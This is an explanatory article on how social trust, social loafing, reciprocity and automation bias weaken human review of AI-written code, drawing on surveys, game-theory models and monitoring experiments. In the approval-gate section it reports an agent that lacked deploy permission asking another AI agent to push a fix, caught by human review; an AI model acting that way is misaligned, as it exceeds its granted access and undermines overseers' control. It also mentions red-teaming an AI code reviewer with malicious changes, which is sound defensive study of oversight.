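# Social trust between reviewers and the human review of AI outputs

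## What human review of AI outputs is, and where trust enters

In human review of AI outputs, people check what an AI system has produced before anyone uses or releases it. Reviewers read the code that models write, try to provoke models into bad behaviour, inspect samples of their answers and decide whether a product can be released. They mostly do this among colleagues. They know who asked for the work, who else is checking it and how awkward it would be to say no, and any of these may change how carefully they check.

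In an invented example, an engineer named Marta asks an AI coding agent to fix a fault in her company's billing software. The agent writes the fix and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change for other people to review and approve. The company requires two approvals. Jonas has already given one, and Marta now asks Ruth for the other. Ruth has her own work waiting, knows that Marta is careful, and can see Jonas's approval at the top of the page.

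If the company keeps its code on the hosting site GitHub, Marta cannot fill the gap by approving the agent's work herself. GitHub's guide to its own coding agent, *Review output from Copilot*, says that a user's approval of the agent's work does not count toward the required number of approvals. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* applies the rule to the developer who gave the agent its task, and explains that the rule is meant to ensure an independent review before the change joins the main code. The rule guarantees a second person, but whether Ruth's judgement is independent depends on her relationships with Marta, Jonas and the agent.

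### Three relations in one approval

Marta is the colleague responsible for the agent's code, though she wrote none of it. Social trust means that Ruth relies on Marta's competence or diligence instead of inspecting the code herself. A fault can then get through if Marta only glanced at the code and Ruth assumed she had studied it. Reciprocity, the returning of favours, can also affect the review. If Marta approved two of Ruth's changes last week, Ruth may feel she owes Marta an approval. Ruth also faces an objection cost, which is what she expects to lose, socially or professionally, by blocking a colleague's work.

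This relation remains when an AI writes the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries what shapes their initial trust in a pull request. For AI-authored changes, 57.5% named the expertise of the person who prompted the tool and 32.3% named the tool's reputation. In addition, 64.9% rated their initial trust in AI-authored code below their trust in code written by people. So a reviewer can distrust the tool and still rely on the colleague who prompted it. These are questionnaire answers, which are weak evidence of how carefully anyone reads the code.

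Jonas and Ruth share the job of reviewing, which can lead to social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task than into a solitary one. Jonas may have skimmed because he expected Ruth to be thorough, while Ruth skims because Jonas has approved. Review software makes his verdict hard to miss. Bacchelli and Bird's *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* describes CodeFlow, a Microsoft tool that lists every reviewer and shows who has signed off. Thongtanunam and Hassan's *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality* (2021) quotes a reviewer on the open-source project OpenStack who justified a favourable vote by noting that an earlier reviewer had voted for the patch. It also quotes one who voted against a patch in support of an earlier reviewer's criticism, so a colleague's visible opinion can spread doubt as well as approval.

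The remaining party is the agent. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of doing one's own checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides its results into errors of omission and errors of commission. Ruth commits an error of omission if she never checks stored card numbers because the agent raised no warning about them. If the agent recommends deleting a validation step as redundant and she wrongly agrees, that is an error of commission. Habituation, a fall in scrutiny after repeatedly reviewing work that mostly passes, can set in with the agent's code or with Marta's requests.

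The fellow reviewer may now also be a machine. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced a setting, off by default, that lets the AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number. Administrators choose whether to allow it and for which files. If Jonas's approval had come from Copilot, Ruth's reliance on it would be automation bias, though the page in front of her would look much the same. Software practitioners in *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) worried about full automation, in which one AI reviews what another has written and may miss its errors.

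### The four kinds of review

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to software before it is accepted. The practice grew out of the inspection that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, in which a group went through a program line by line in long meetings. Bacchelli and Bird define the modern form as informal, tool-based and regular. *Appendix to Code Reviewing in the Trenches* (Greiler, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes the process on four teams at Microsoft. The author prepares the change and, ideally, describes it. Then the author or the software picks reviewers; on these teams, authors typically named one or two required reviewers and copied in the wider group. The reviewers comment and the author revises, repeatedly if needed, until the reviewers approve the change and it joins the main code. When the author is an AI agent, Marta or Ruth can ask it for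 the revision in a comment.

Social relations enter at the second of these steps, before anyone starts reading, because the author often decides whom to ask.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model behave badly in order to find its faults. Testers write prompts or tasks that might defeat the model's safeguards, record what gets through and report it to the people who can fix it. Clinton, deputy head of information security at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an example in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*. Before the company relies on a new AI code reviewer, his team tries to slip malicious changes past it.

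An output audit checks a sample of a model's outputs against a stated standard. The auditor judges each item and counts the failures to estimate how often the model fails overall, but this will miss most individual faults. Anthropic uses a similar method for code that Claude reviews and merges. According to Clinton, the company logs each automated approval with its reasoning, and people examine a sample weighted toward the riskier changes.

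An approval gate is a point at which work cannot proceed until named people have agreed. Examples include the two-approval rule in Marta's company and a launch decision. A gate can stop work, but it does not guarantee that anybody has read what they are approving. Clinton reports that, after a model upgrade, an agent that diagnosed incidents but had no permission to deploy repairs messaged another Claude agent on its own initiative and asked it to push a fix. A human review gate caught the request. Companies also change their gates. Anthropic, for example, lets teams approve their own projects at the security-planning stage if Claude rates the launch as low enough in risk.

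### Not looking and not objecting

Suppose the agent's fix charges some customers twice, and Ruth approves it. Perhaps she never opened the file, or skimmed it, or let Marta's explanation stand in for a reading. That is a failure to look. Or she noticed the problem, thought about Marta's deadline and the argument that would follow, and approved anyway, which is a failure to object. (She may also have read with care and missed it. That happens between strangers too, and trust need not have anything to do with it.)

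Time pressure pushes reviewers to skip inspecting the work. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which launched a paid reviewing tool, reported customers' complaints that developers were stretched thin and that many pull requests got a skim. Anthropic had reason to stress this because it was selling the tool, but developers at Microsoft described similar trouble years earlier. One of them told Greiler and colleagues about changes so hard to follow that the author explains them and "you're going to parrot back what they say". A reviewer who does this has looked at the change without inspecting it.

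A reviewer's failure to object is harder to observe. *Code Review Anxiety* (Lee, 2024) describes anxious reviewers who put reviews off, avoid them altogether or rubber-stamp them, and a rubber stamp can hide either failure. Of the 911 developers who answered the Microsoft survey, 61% said they used face-to-face conversation for issues that might reflect badly on someone else. A reviewer who approves work without a written objection may therefore have raised a problem in person or not raised it at all.

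Each of Ruth's relationships can lead to both failures, not looking and not objecting, but in different proportions. With Jonas, she is likelier not to look, although his approval might also make her doubt a fault she has seen. With the agent, the risk is again mostly that she won't look, because few people worry about offending software. But turning down the agent's code also means turning down Marta's request, which makes it harder to object. The two failures need different remedies. An hour of protected reading time helps a reviewer who would otherwise skim, but not one who spots a fault and keeps quiet.

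### Why code review supplies most of the evidence

Code review leaves records. CodeFlow stores its reviews on a central server, and open-source projects keep theirs in public, with names, times, comments and votes. These public records let Thongtanunam and Hassan study 83,750 patches from two open-source projects, OpenStack and Qt. Red-teaming, output audits and launch decisions happen mostly inside companies and leave far less data for outsiders to study.

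Code is also where people already review AI output in bulk. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company in May 2026, and warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of Google's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it. In DX's *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*, developers at more than 500 organisations estimated a lower share, about 30% of merged code in early 2026.

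Humans do not review every AI output. Amplifying (2026), a small research outfit, found an agent's public mark on 21% of the 600 most recent public pull requests on GitHub. It also found that 45.5% of 268 merged pull requests from agents in significant projects had a human reviewer. Anthropic reserves human review for regulated or critical code, according to Clinton. Evidence about how colleagues influence each other's reviews applies only to changes that a colleague reviews.

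The records also seldom give reasons for a reviewer's decision. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* that repository traces offer limited access to criteria reviewers never write down. An approval without comment looks the same whether Ruth read every line or none. The records can't show the detection rate, the share of real faults a reviewer finds, because nobody knows how many faults there were. Counting comments about defects is a poor substitute. Bacchelli and Bird found that only a small proportion of comments were about defects, even though developers ranked finding defects as their main motive, since reviewers also use the process to share knowledge and suggest better solutions. The OpenStack and Qt patches date from 2019 or earlier, so they can show how reviewers treat colleagues but contain almost nothing about how reviewers treat AI.

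### What trust is good for

A team that trusted nobody would get little done. Careful reading is worthwhile when the chance of a fault, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the damage it would do, exceeds the reading time. Suppose a fault would take 200 hours to fix, and Ruth catches half of the faults in code she reads carefully. If one in fifty of a colleague's changes has such a fault, a careful reading saves two hours on average, so it is worth spending an hour on. If only one in five hundred does, the average saving is twelve minutes, and the hour is better spent on someone else's code.

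Reviewers seem to check work less closely once they know and trust the developer. One Microsoft developer told Greiler and colleagues that "as you get to know the developers you normalize", meaning that a reviewer learns each person's strengths and weaknesses and stops commenting on everything. In a survey of users of the programming language Rust in *Trusting code in the wild* (2023), 50.5% said that the reputations of the developers whose packages they build on always or often affect how carefully they review changes. Once they had established initial trust, they were less likely to review each later update.

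Relying on Marta's record saves Ruth effort only if that record covers the kind of work under review, which is less certain when an AI agent writes the code. Marta earned her reputation by writing good code, but Ruth needs to know how well Marta checks code she did not write, and Marta may have no record of that.

Trust can also make criticism easier to give, when it means confidence that a colleague will take an objection well rather than reliance in place of inspection. In the Microsoft survey, 84.9% of respondents said that they appreciated reviewers' feedback on their code, though 34% worried about being judged. A reviewer who knows that Marta welcomes comments has less to fear from making one, so the same familiarity that tempts Ruth to skim may also help her speak up. That familiarity grows out of ordinary dealings between colleagues, some of which AI agents are taking over. Anthropic's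 *When AI builds itself* quotes an employee who described work as having run on "a gift economy of small favors", each of which left a little debt and a little mutual awareness. The employee wrote that Claude does the favor faster and leaves no debt.

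## Why a second reviewer can add little

A company that asks for two approvals expects the second reviewer to catch what the first one missed. Suppose Jonas and Ruth each find 70% of the serious faults in the code they review and miss the other 30%. If their misses are independent, a fault has a 9% chance (0.30 × 0.30) of getting past both of them, so together they find 91%.

Their misses may well have something to do with each other. If r is the correlation between them, both reviewers miss a fault with probability

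q² + r·q(1 − q).

The first term is the chance that two independent readers both miss a fault, and the second is the extra chance added when readers tend to miss the same faults. At r = 1 they miss exactly the same faults, so the formula reduces to q and the second reader catches nothing the first missed.

Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even if they never speak. Suppose half of all faults are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 50%. Each reviewer still finds 70% overall. But both miss 1% of the easy faults and 25% of the hard ones, so both miss 13% of all faults, compared with 9% if their misses were independent. This corresponds to an r of about 0.19. Social trust can push r higher. If both reviewers start from Marta's explanation of the change, a mistake in it will mislead them in the same place. A mistake in the agent's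 own summary would have the same effect, but through misplaced trust in the AI rather than social trust.

Sharing the job may also lower d. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared responsibility for watching an automated system found 25% fewer of its failures than people who watched alone. A 25% reduction would lower d from 0.70 to 0.525.

| Reviewers | Detection rate of each | Correlation of misses | Faults found |
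|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | none | 70% |
| Two | 0.70 | 0 | 91% |
| Two | 0.70 | 0.3 | 85% |
| Two | 0.525 | 0 | 77% |
| Two | 0.525 | 0.3 | 70% |

These numbers are invented for illustration, and the correlation of 0.3 is a guess. In this example, the second reviewer adds nothing only if both people put in less effort and their misses are correlated. If Jonas reads as he would alone and only Ruth drops to 0.525, the pair still finds about 79% with a correlation of 0.3.

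### What Ruth gains by reading

A competent reviewer might find fewer faults in company than alone simply because reading has become a worse use of her time. A second illustration made for this text takes the earlier weighing of a reading's benefit against its cost and adds Ruth's colleagues and the objection cost. She inspects the code when

p·d·(m·B − s) > c.

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the change contains a serious fault, and d is her chance of finding the fault if she reads. B is the value to her of stopping a fault that would otherwise get through, and m is her estimate of the chance that nobody else will catch it. s is what she loses by objecting, which applies only if she finds something and blocks the change. c is the effort of reading, which she spends whether or not she finds a fault. B, s and c can all be measured in hours.

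Take p = 0.05, d = 0.7, m = 1, B = 100, s = 0 and c = 2. Reading brings Ruth 3.5 hours on average and costs her 2, so she reads. Any one of the following then stops her:

- She trusts Marta's work more, and p falls to 0.02. Reading now brings 1.4 hours.
- She trusts Jonas to have found 70% of any faults, and m falls to 0.3. Reading brings 1.05 hours.
- She expects a row that would cost her the equivalent of 50 hours, and s rises to 50. Reading brings 1.75 hours.

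The break-even points are a p of about 2.9%, an m of 0.57 and an s of 43. Social trust affects p through Marta and m through Jonas. Trust in the agent would also lower p, so an onlooker can't tell from Ruth's behaviour alone whether she is trusting Marta or the agent.

The objection cost affects review indirectly. With s at 50, Ruth would still block the change if somebody showed her the fault, because stopping it is worth 100, but she doesn't look for the fault herself. What seems to be inattention can therefore start as a wish to avoid an argument. If m is also 0.3, the bracket turns negative. She would then keep quiet about whatever she found, so no amount of protected reading time would get her to read.

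### Sharing the work

As *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarizes the psychologists Karau and Williams (1993), people loaf more when nobody can evaluate their individual contribution, when they see little value in the task, when a co-worker is doing it well and when their contribution duplicates someone else's. A second approval fits this description fairly closely, because it duplicates the first by design and nobody can tell from a bare approval how well Ruth read.

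The presence of others can also make people work harder. According to the same summary, people put more effort into simple, well-practised tasks when others are present, and they compete when their contributions are recognisable. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, expected people who checked engineering inspection data in pairs to loaf, but they did not. Both works treat loafing as a tendency people show under certain conditions, so it would be a mistake to assume that it reduces every second reviewer's contribution by the same amount.

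Economists reach a similar conclusion by assuming only self-interest. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, models a team whose members each watch a system for errors. One undetected error crashes the system, and everyone suffers the same penalty. As the team grows, each member's effort matters less because a colleague may catch the error anyway, so each member's best choice is to put in less effort and miss more errors. A larger team makes the system safer only if the extra members more than make up for the lost effort.

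Cheng uses an elasticity to determine whether a larger team helps, but the condition can also be stated as how much effort one person needs to halve her misses, and then to halve them again. If each halving takes more effort than the last, spreading the work helps, and crashes become rarer as the team grows. If every halving takes the same effort, the whole team does exactly as much checking as one person would have done, and the chance of a crash doesn't change. If later halvings take less effort, a larger team lets more errors through. That last case is plausible for code review, where much of the work may lie in understanding the change. Two reviewers who each stop halfway to understanding it may find fewer errors than one who understands it fully.

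Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* considers groups whose members have different benefits and costs. Where reliability depends on the sum of everyone's effort, or on the best single effort, only the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does any work, and everyone else free rides. Even that person does too little, because people weigh only their own benefit. Suppose the double-charging fault would take up 100 hours of Ruth's time and another 100 hours of other teams' time. With p at 0.02, a two-hour reading saves the company 2.8 hours on average, but it saves Ruth only 1.4, less than the reading takes, so she skips it.

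Varian also looks at people who act in turn, as reviewers usually do. If the second person can see how much the first has done, reliability is no higher than when both act at the same time, and it may be lower, because the first can now do nothing and leave the work to the second. Varian therefore advises letting the person with less to gain go first, so that the one with more to gain does the work. But this result holds only if Ruth can see how hard Jonas worked, and his approval doesn't show her that.

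The incentives change if Jonas reviews only the database files and Ruth reviews only the payment code. Reliability then depends on the less careful reviewer, which Varian calls the weakest-link case. They can't free ride, because neither checks the other's files, but neither has a reason to be more careful than the other.

### Leaving it to the other reviewer

*Code Review Participation* (Kitagawa, Hata and colleagues, 2016) applies a standard game about shared work to reviewers. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If either one shovels, both get home, but each would prefer the other to do it. In the review version, two people each choose whether to review. A review is worth b to both and takes effort c. If both review, they split the effort and each gets b − c/2. If only one does, that person gets b − c and the other gets b. If neither does, both get nothing.

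If b is greater than c, Ruth does best to review when Jonas won't and to skip when he will. The game has two stable outcomes in which exactly one person reviews. When Ruth is unsure whether Jonas will review, she should review if the chance that he will is below 1 − c/(2b − c).

Kitagawa and colleagues compared this with review records from the open-source projects Qt and OpenStack. About 1% of Qt patches and 7% of OpenStack patches had only one reviewer, and manual inspection showed that for some of these, other people were invited but never responded. To match the overall pattern, b had to be 8.3 times c. At that ratio, Ruth should skip her review only if she is more than about 94% sure that Jonas will do his.

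The fit is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers inferred the benefit from the same participation it was meant to explain. It is also odd that the model halves the effort when two people review, since, unlike two people sharing the shovelling, both have to read the change. If each makes the full effort, the threshold falls to about 88%. The model also gives the whole benefit to a single review, so it assumes that a second one catches nothing new. It models who takes part in review, and it counts someone who votes without reading as taking part. These records, too, cover only people's dealings with each other.

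In the model, neither reviewer knows what the other has done. Kitagawa and colleagues concede that real reviewers often do know, and they planned a later model in which the players move in turn. Seeing Jonas's approval makes it easier for Ruth to skip her own review, since she no longer has to guess whether he will do his.

### Agreeing against one's own judgement

A reviewer can also read the code, suspect a fault and still have a good reason to approve. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) describe people who decide one after another and can see what those before them chose. A cascade begins when the next person does best to copy the others, regardless of her own information.

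Suppose a difficult change needs several approvals and is as likely to be bad as good. Each reviewer forms a private opinion that is right 70% of the time. Jonas and another colleague, Priya, have both approved. Ruth reads the change and has doubts, but two opinions in favour and one against still make the odds 7 to 3 that it is good, so she approves. She would also have approved if she had liked it, so the next reviewer learns nothing from her approval. That reviewer and everyone after are in the same position as Ruth. A bad change has a 9% chance of getting past both Jonas and Priya, and if it does, ten more reviewers like Ruth won't stop it.

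Ruth's social trust in Jonas and Priya is sound, given what she can see, and she is neither lazy nor afraid. But she sees their verdicts without the evidence behind them. A comment such as "this charges the customer twice" would let her check the claim, and one such comment could end the cascade. The survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), finds that watching others can either pool information efficiently or block learning completely. In code review, which of these happens depends a lot on whether people write down their reasons.

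### Returning favours

In the snowdrift game the two reviewers meet once, but Marta and Ruth review each other's work every week, so they can trade easy approvals. Suppose an easy approval saves the author g hours of waiting and revising, and adds k hours of later repairs for the reviewer. In a single encounter Ruth has no selfish reason to give one. Now suppose that after each round there is a chance, δ, that the two will deal with each other again, and that a strict review ends the exchange of favours for good. Then, by the usual reasoning about repeated games, both keep giving easy approvals as long as δ·g is at least k. If an easy approval saves the author four hours and takes the reviewer one, a 25% chance of meeting again is enough, and colleagues on a stable team are nearly certain to meet again.

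Both of them gain from this arrangement, while customers and other teams suffer from the faults. It works the same way no matter who or what wrote the code, because the favour goes to Marta. Neither of them has to believe that the other's code is good, so reciprocity can weaken a review even where there is no social trust.

The same reasoning can support careful reviewing. If a thorough reading helps the author more than it burdens the reviewer, two colleagues can trade thorough readings and punish skimming. The theory doesn't predict which arrangement a team will settle on, but easy approvals have the advantage of being visible to both sides. Marta knows within minutes whether Ruth has approved her change, but she may never find out whether Ruth read it.

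### Can an extra checker make things worse?

In the work discussed so far, adding a second reviewer would probably do no worse than waste a salary, except in one case in Cheng's model. The political scientist Scott Sagan gave a stronger warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written when the United States was adding guards at nuclear sites after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He warned that more security forces could produce less security.

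Sagan gives three mechanisms. An added component can bring in a fault that disables all the others, as when a new guard works for the attackers. People may shirk because others are on duty. And an organisation that feels safer may take more risks, which Sagan calls overcompensation. In his essay *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman connects shirking with the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, apparently caused by switches installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in the spacecraft's reviews, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the fault. The crash doesn't show whether he is right, because a hundred diligent people all working from the same wrong drawing would also have missed it.

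Overcompensation matters for code review because it affects the author. Marta may check the agent's work less carefully if she knows that two people will review it after her. If 5% of her changes contain a serious fault, one reviewer with a detection rate of 0.70 lets 1.5% of changes through with a fault, and two independent reviewers with the same rate let through 0.45%. Her fault rate would have to more than triple before the second reviewer did harm. The weakened pair in the last row of the table finds no more faults than one person would alone, so any extra carelessness by Marta leaves the company worse off than with a single reviewer.

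Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect each other's performance but doubts the size of the effect. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn instead assumes that each extra guard lowers it by 15% of its current value. If guards succeed or fail independently, a second guard helps even on Sagan's figures, raising overall effectiveness from 75% to a peak of 84%, though it falls to 56% with five guards. On Bunn's figures, it reaches about 92% with five. Nobody had published data on how strong the effects were, and Bunn concluded that it was impossible to tell from first principles which curve was right.

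Bunn also describes effects that Sagan left out. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, and more colleagues might persuade them to stay. A reviewer who expects a colleague to back her may likewise find it easier to object. But when a manager adds guards by giving the existing ones longer hours, the guards get tired. A rule that doubles the number of approvals without adding reviewers risks tiring the reviewers in the same way.

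In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer. Infiltration by insiders made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made the infiltration problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause this reversal by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to it. The simulation tests whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, and contains no measurements of real guards. It also suggests that the comparison with code review is limited, because an extra guard can let attackers in, but an extra reviewer who merely skims can't cancel a colleague's objection. As long as any reviewer can block a change, a second one does harm only by changing how Marta or Jonas works.

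### When trust is the right response

When faults are rare enough, Ruth's time is better spent on other work, and Marta doesn't need an exceptional record to reach that point. Suppose Ruth starts by treating Marta as if she had made one faulty change in twenty. After sixteen more changes without a fault, the rate falls to one in thirty-six, or 2.8%, just under the break-even point.

Relying on Jonas can be just as sensible. *Modern Code Review Performance and Human Factors*, a briefing on 18 studies, reports that expertise in the part of the system under review is a good indicator of review quality. In the Chromium browser project, files that experienced reviewers had checked were less vulnerable. These are correlations from reviews of human-written code, but they give Ruth a reason to lower m when Jonas knows the billing software well.

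A record supports trust only if it covers the right thing. When an agent writes the code, p depends on how often the agent errs and on how much Marta catches before she asks for a review. If the agent puts a serious fault into 10% of its changes and Marta catches 80% of those, 2% of the changes that reach Ruth are faulty, and Ruth can skip her review. If Marta only glances at the code and catches 30%, the figure is 7%, and reading a change is worth 4.9 hours to Ruth. Ruth's estimate of the agent is the same in both cases. She is mistaken about Marta's diligence, which is a matter of social trust.

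Liking a colleague is no substitute for knowing their track record. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* warns managers about the "halo effect", which leads them to assume that a well-liked employee is trustworthy. The guide is about theft and sabotage, but a reviewer could just as easily assume that a pleasant colleague is careful.

The most serious weakness in the case for trust is that a clean record is weak evidence of good work unless somebody would have noticed the faults. Once Ruth and Jonas stop reading Marta's changes, they stop finding faults in them. Her record then improves, which seems to justify the decision to stop reading, and this can go on until customers complain.

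To tell warranted trust from neglect, a company has to find out how many faults the trusted work contains. Time spent on a review won't show this. In *Lean back or lean in?*, participants who checked circuit boards after a reliable robot had inspected them searched almost the whole of each board, yet overlooked more of the robot's misses than people who had worked alone. These participants were trusting a machine, not a colleague. Planting faults in Marta's changes would show how closely Ruth reads them, but someone who skims for good reasons would also miss many of the faults.

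To test whether Ruth's trust was warranted, somebody who doesn't know whose changes they are could fully inspect a random sample of those she passed quickly. If the rate of serious faults is below her break-even point, 2.9% in the example, her trust was warranted. If it is higher, reading the changes would have been worth her time and she was neglecting it. The inspector would need to check a little over 100 changes without finding a fault to be 95% certain that the rate is below 2.9%, or about 150 if the inspector finds only 70% of faults.

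An easier check is whether Ruth's scrutiny changes when the evidence about Marta's work changes. Warranted trust should drop after one of Marta's changes charges customers twice, and it should start again from a lower level when Marta hands the coding to an agent. If Ruth keeps approving changes at the same speed after both events, she can't be relying on Marta's record.

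## Experiments in which two people check the same work

In a laboratory, the experimenter plants the faults and can count how many each person misses. Most experiments on paired checking ask people to supervise an automated system, so a participant can rely on the machine, a partner or both. To separate these two kinds of reliance, an experimenter can first measure automation bias by comparing people who work with and without the machine, and then give some of the people with the machine a human partner.

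### Two people watching one machine

Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, makes both comparisons. In the first, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map for 100 events that called for a button press. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response, but it failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the others. Nobody had a partner, so the extra misses were automation bias. They were more common among students who felt they could off-load responsibility onto the aid, much as they might have felt about a colleague.

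The second experiment added a colleague. Skitka had some reason to expect loafing, because in an earlier study people watching a screen for brief flashes had made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in 48 pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons, and the co-pilot helped watch for events. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives, such as reporting a gauge in the red zone when it was not. Skitka told all the students that the aid could be wrong and that the instruments were always right.

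On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible errors of each kind. Having a second crew member did not significantly change either average. If two people each miss 1.85 of six events, and their misses are independent, they would both miss only about 0.6 events. With 48 crews of each kind and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, an improvement that large would very probably have shown up in the results, but an improvement of half an event might not have.

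The co-pilots were limited as second monitors. Skitka also gave them 75 multiplication problems, to stand in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot pressed the buttons, so a co-pilot who noticed a mistake had to get the pilot to act on it. The scores can't separate co-pilots who failed to look from those who saw something and kept quiet. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, add that Skitka's experiment did not measure how closely each person monitored, which makes it hard to attribute the result to social loafing. For code review, the arithmetic is less of a flaw than it looks, because Ruth, like the co-pilots, has other work to do.

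Training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments and a second group that they must. A third group also learned about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. Commission errors averaged 3.84 in the first group, 3.31 in the second and 2.59 in the third. Explaining the errors worked better than ordering people to check, though the third group still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each directive had no effect on either kind of error. Training therefore partly corrected misplaced trust in the machine, but these results don't show how far pilots and co-pilots trusted each other.

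### The promise of individual feedback

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured checking directly. Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies, changed coolant and supervised an automatic process that reported on a series of reaction chambers. To verify a report, a participant had to open two readings, and the software logged every click. Some participants supervised the process alone. Others believed that they shared this one task with the person at the next workstation and that only their joint result would count.

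People working alone fully checked an average of 112.3 of the 144 reports, while people who shared the task fully checked 84.6. The gap widened during the 48-minute session, as people working alone checked slightly more over time and people sharing the task checked slightly less. The automation never made a mistake, so both groups had the same evidence that it was reliable. They differed in whether they thought they had a partner, which makes this a clearer demonstration of social loafing than Skitka's.

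Two partners together covered 125 reports, while one person working alone covered 112.3. Cymek and colleagues found no significant difference between these totals and concluded that loafing can largely cancel the benefit of a second person. The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence for loafing, partly because the study had few pairs to compare. Also, two people who each checked as much as the solo participants would have covered only about 137 reports, so the pairs achieved roughly half of the possible gain.

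A second reviewer can add less than expected because each person checks less or because both skip the same reports. The figures here point to the first cause. Two people who each check 84.6 reports, chosen independently, would together cover about 119. The real pairs covered slightly more, so their checks overlapped no more than chance would predict. But partitions kept them from seeing each other's choices, whereas Ruth can see what Jonas has approved and commented on.

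These researchers tested accountability as a remedy. In Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel's *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), some of the people who shared the monitoring expected the experimenters to track their individual performance and report it to them afterwards. They loafed less than those who expected no report. In the *Redundant Automation Monitoring* experiments, people sharing the task each found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. When participants expected individual feedback, each found about as many failures as a person working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

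The feedback was to come only after the experiment, so the participants monitored better because they expected it, not because they learned from it. A company can't get the same effect just by recording who approved a change, because Ruth's name is already on her approval. The participants expected to be told how well they had done, and to tell Ruth that, somebody would have to find out which faults she had missed.

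### Checking after somebody else

The people in these monitoring experiments worked at the same time, whereas Ruth reviews after Jonas. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the few experiments in which one person checks after another. The closest to code review is a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs, in which people looked for errors in a document. When a highly reliable person had already checked it, the second checkers showed social trust by spending less time on it, and they missed more errors. This did not happen when the first checker was less reliable.

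People seem to judge a colleague's competence more by results than by reputation. Bertović told some second inspectors that a highly experienced colleague had checked the work before them, and told others only that somebody had. The first inspector had found only 66% of the flaws. According to Cymek, the two groups detected flaws equally well, probably because both could see what the first inspector had missed. Ruth can learn what Jonas misses only if she still reads some of what he approves.

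Cymek and Manzey (2022) tested whether second checkers loaf only when they can see the first checkers' verdicts. Participants did three jobs at once in simulated chemical production, including quality control, which they did alone or as the first or second member of a pair. In one experiment, the second checkers did not see the first checkers' verdicts, and neither group reduced its effort. In another, the second checkers saw verdicts from a partner who was almost never wrong. They verified less over time and missed more defects than people who worked alone. They did not put the effort they saved into the task that was theirs alone. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than people who worked alone.

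Cymek then repeated the comparison with a single task. Participants searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E, using the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time. In the first experiment, nobody saw a partner's marks. First searchers, second searchers and people working alone spent similar amounts of time, and the groups did not differ significantly in how many letters they found. People working alone found 40% of the letters, and pairs found 71%. Two people who searched as well as the solo searchers, and whose misses were independent, would be expected to find 65%.

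In the second experiment, the second searchers saw marks that they believed a partner had made, but Cymek had scripted them. The supposed partner marked every letter in the first three quarters of the images and none of the nine letters in the last quarter.

| | Alone | First searcher | Second searcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per image | 7.6 | 8.9 | 7.0 |
| Letters found in the last quarter, out of nine | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
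| False marks in the whole experiment | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |

The second searchers spent significantly less time than the first searchers, but not significantly less than people working alone. Part of the gap may therefore come from first searchers working harder because they knew somebody would see their marks. The three groups didn't differ significantly in how many letters they found. A pair found 67% of the letters in the last quarter, again far more than one person did.

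The false marks differed much more. A second searcher who adds a mark contradicts a partner who left that spot blank, and Cymek suggests that second searchers therefore want stronger evidence before they mark anything. A reviewer who behaves this way would raise fewer mistaken objections with Marta. They might also leave out faults they were unsure about, although the second searchers showed no clear sign of this. The second searchers had nothing to fear from contradicting their partner, so any caution came from deference or from taking a blank area as evidence that there was nothing to mark.

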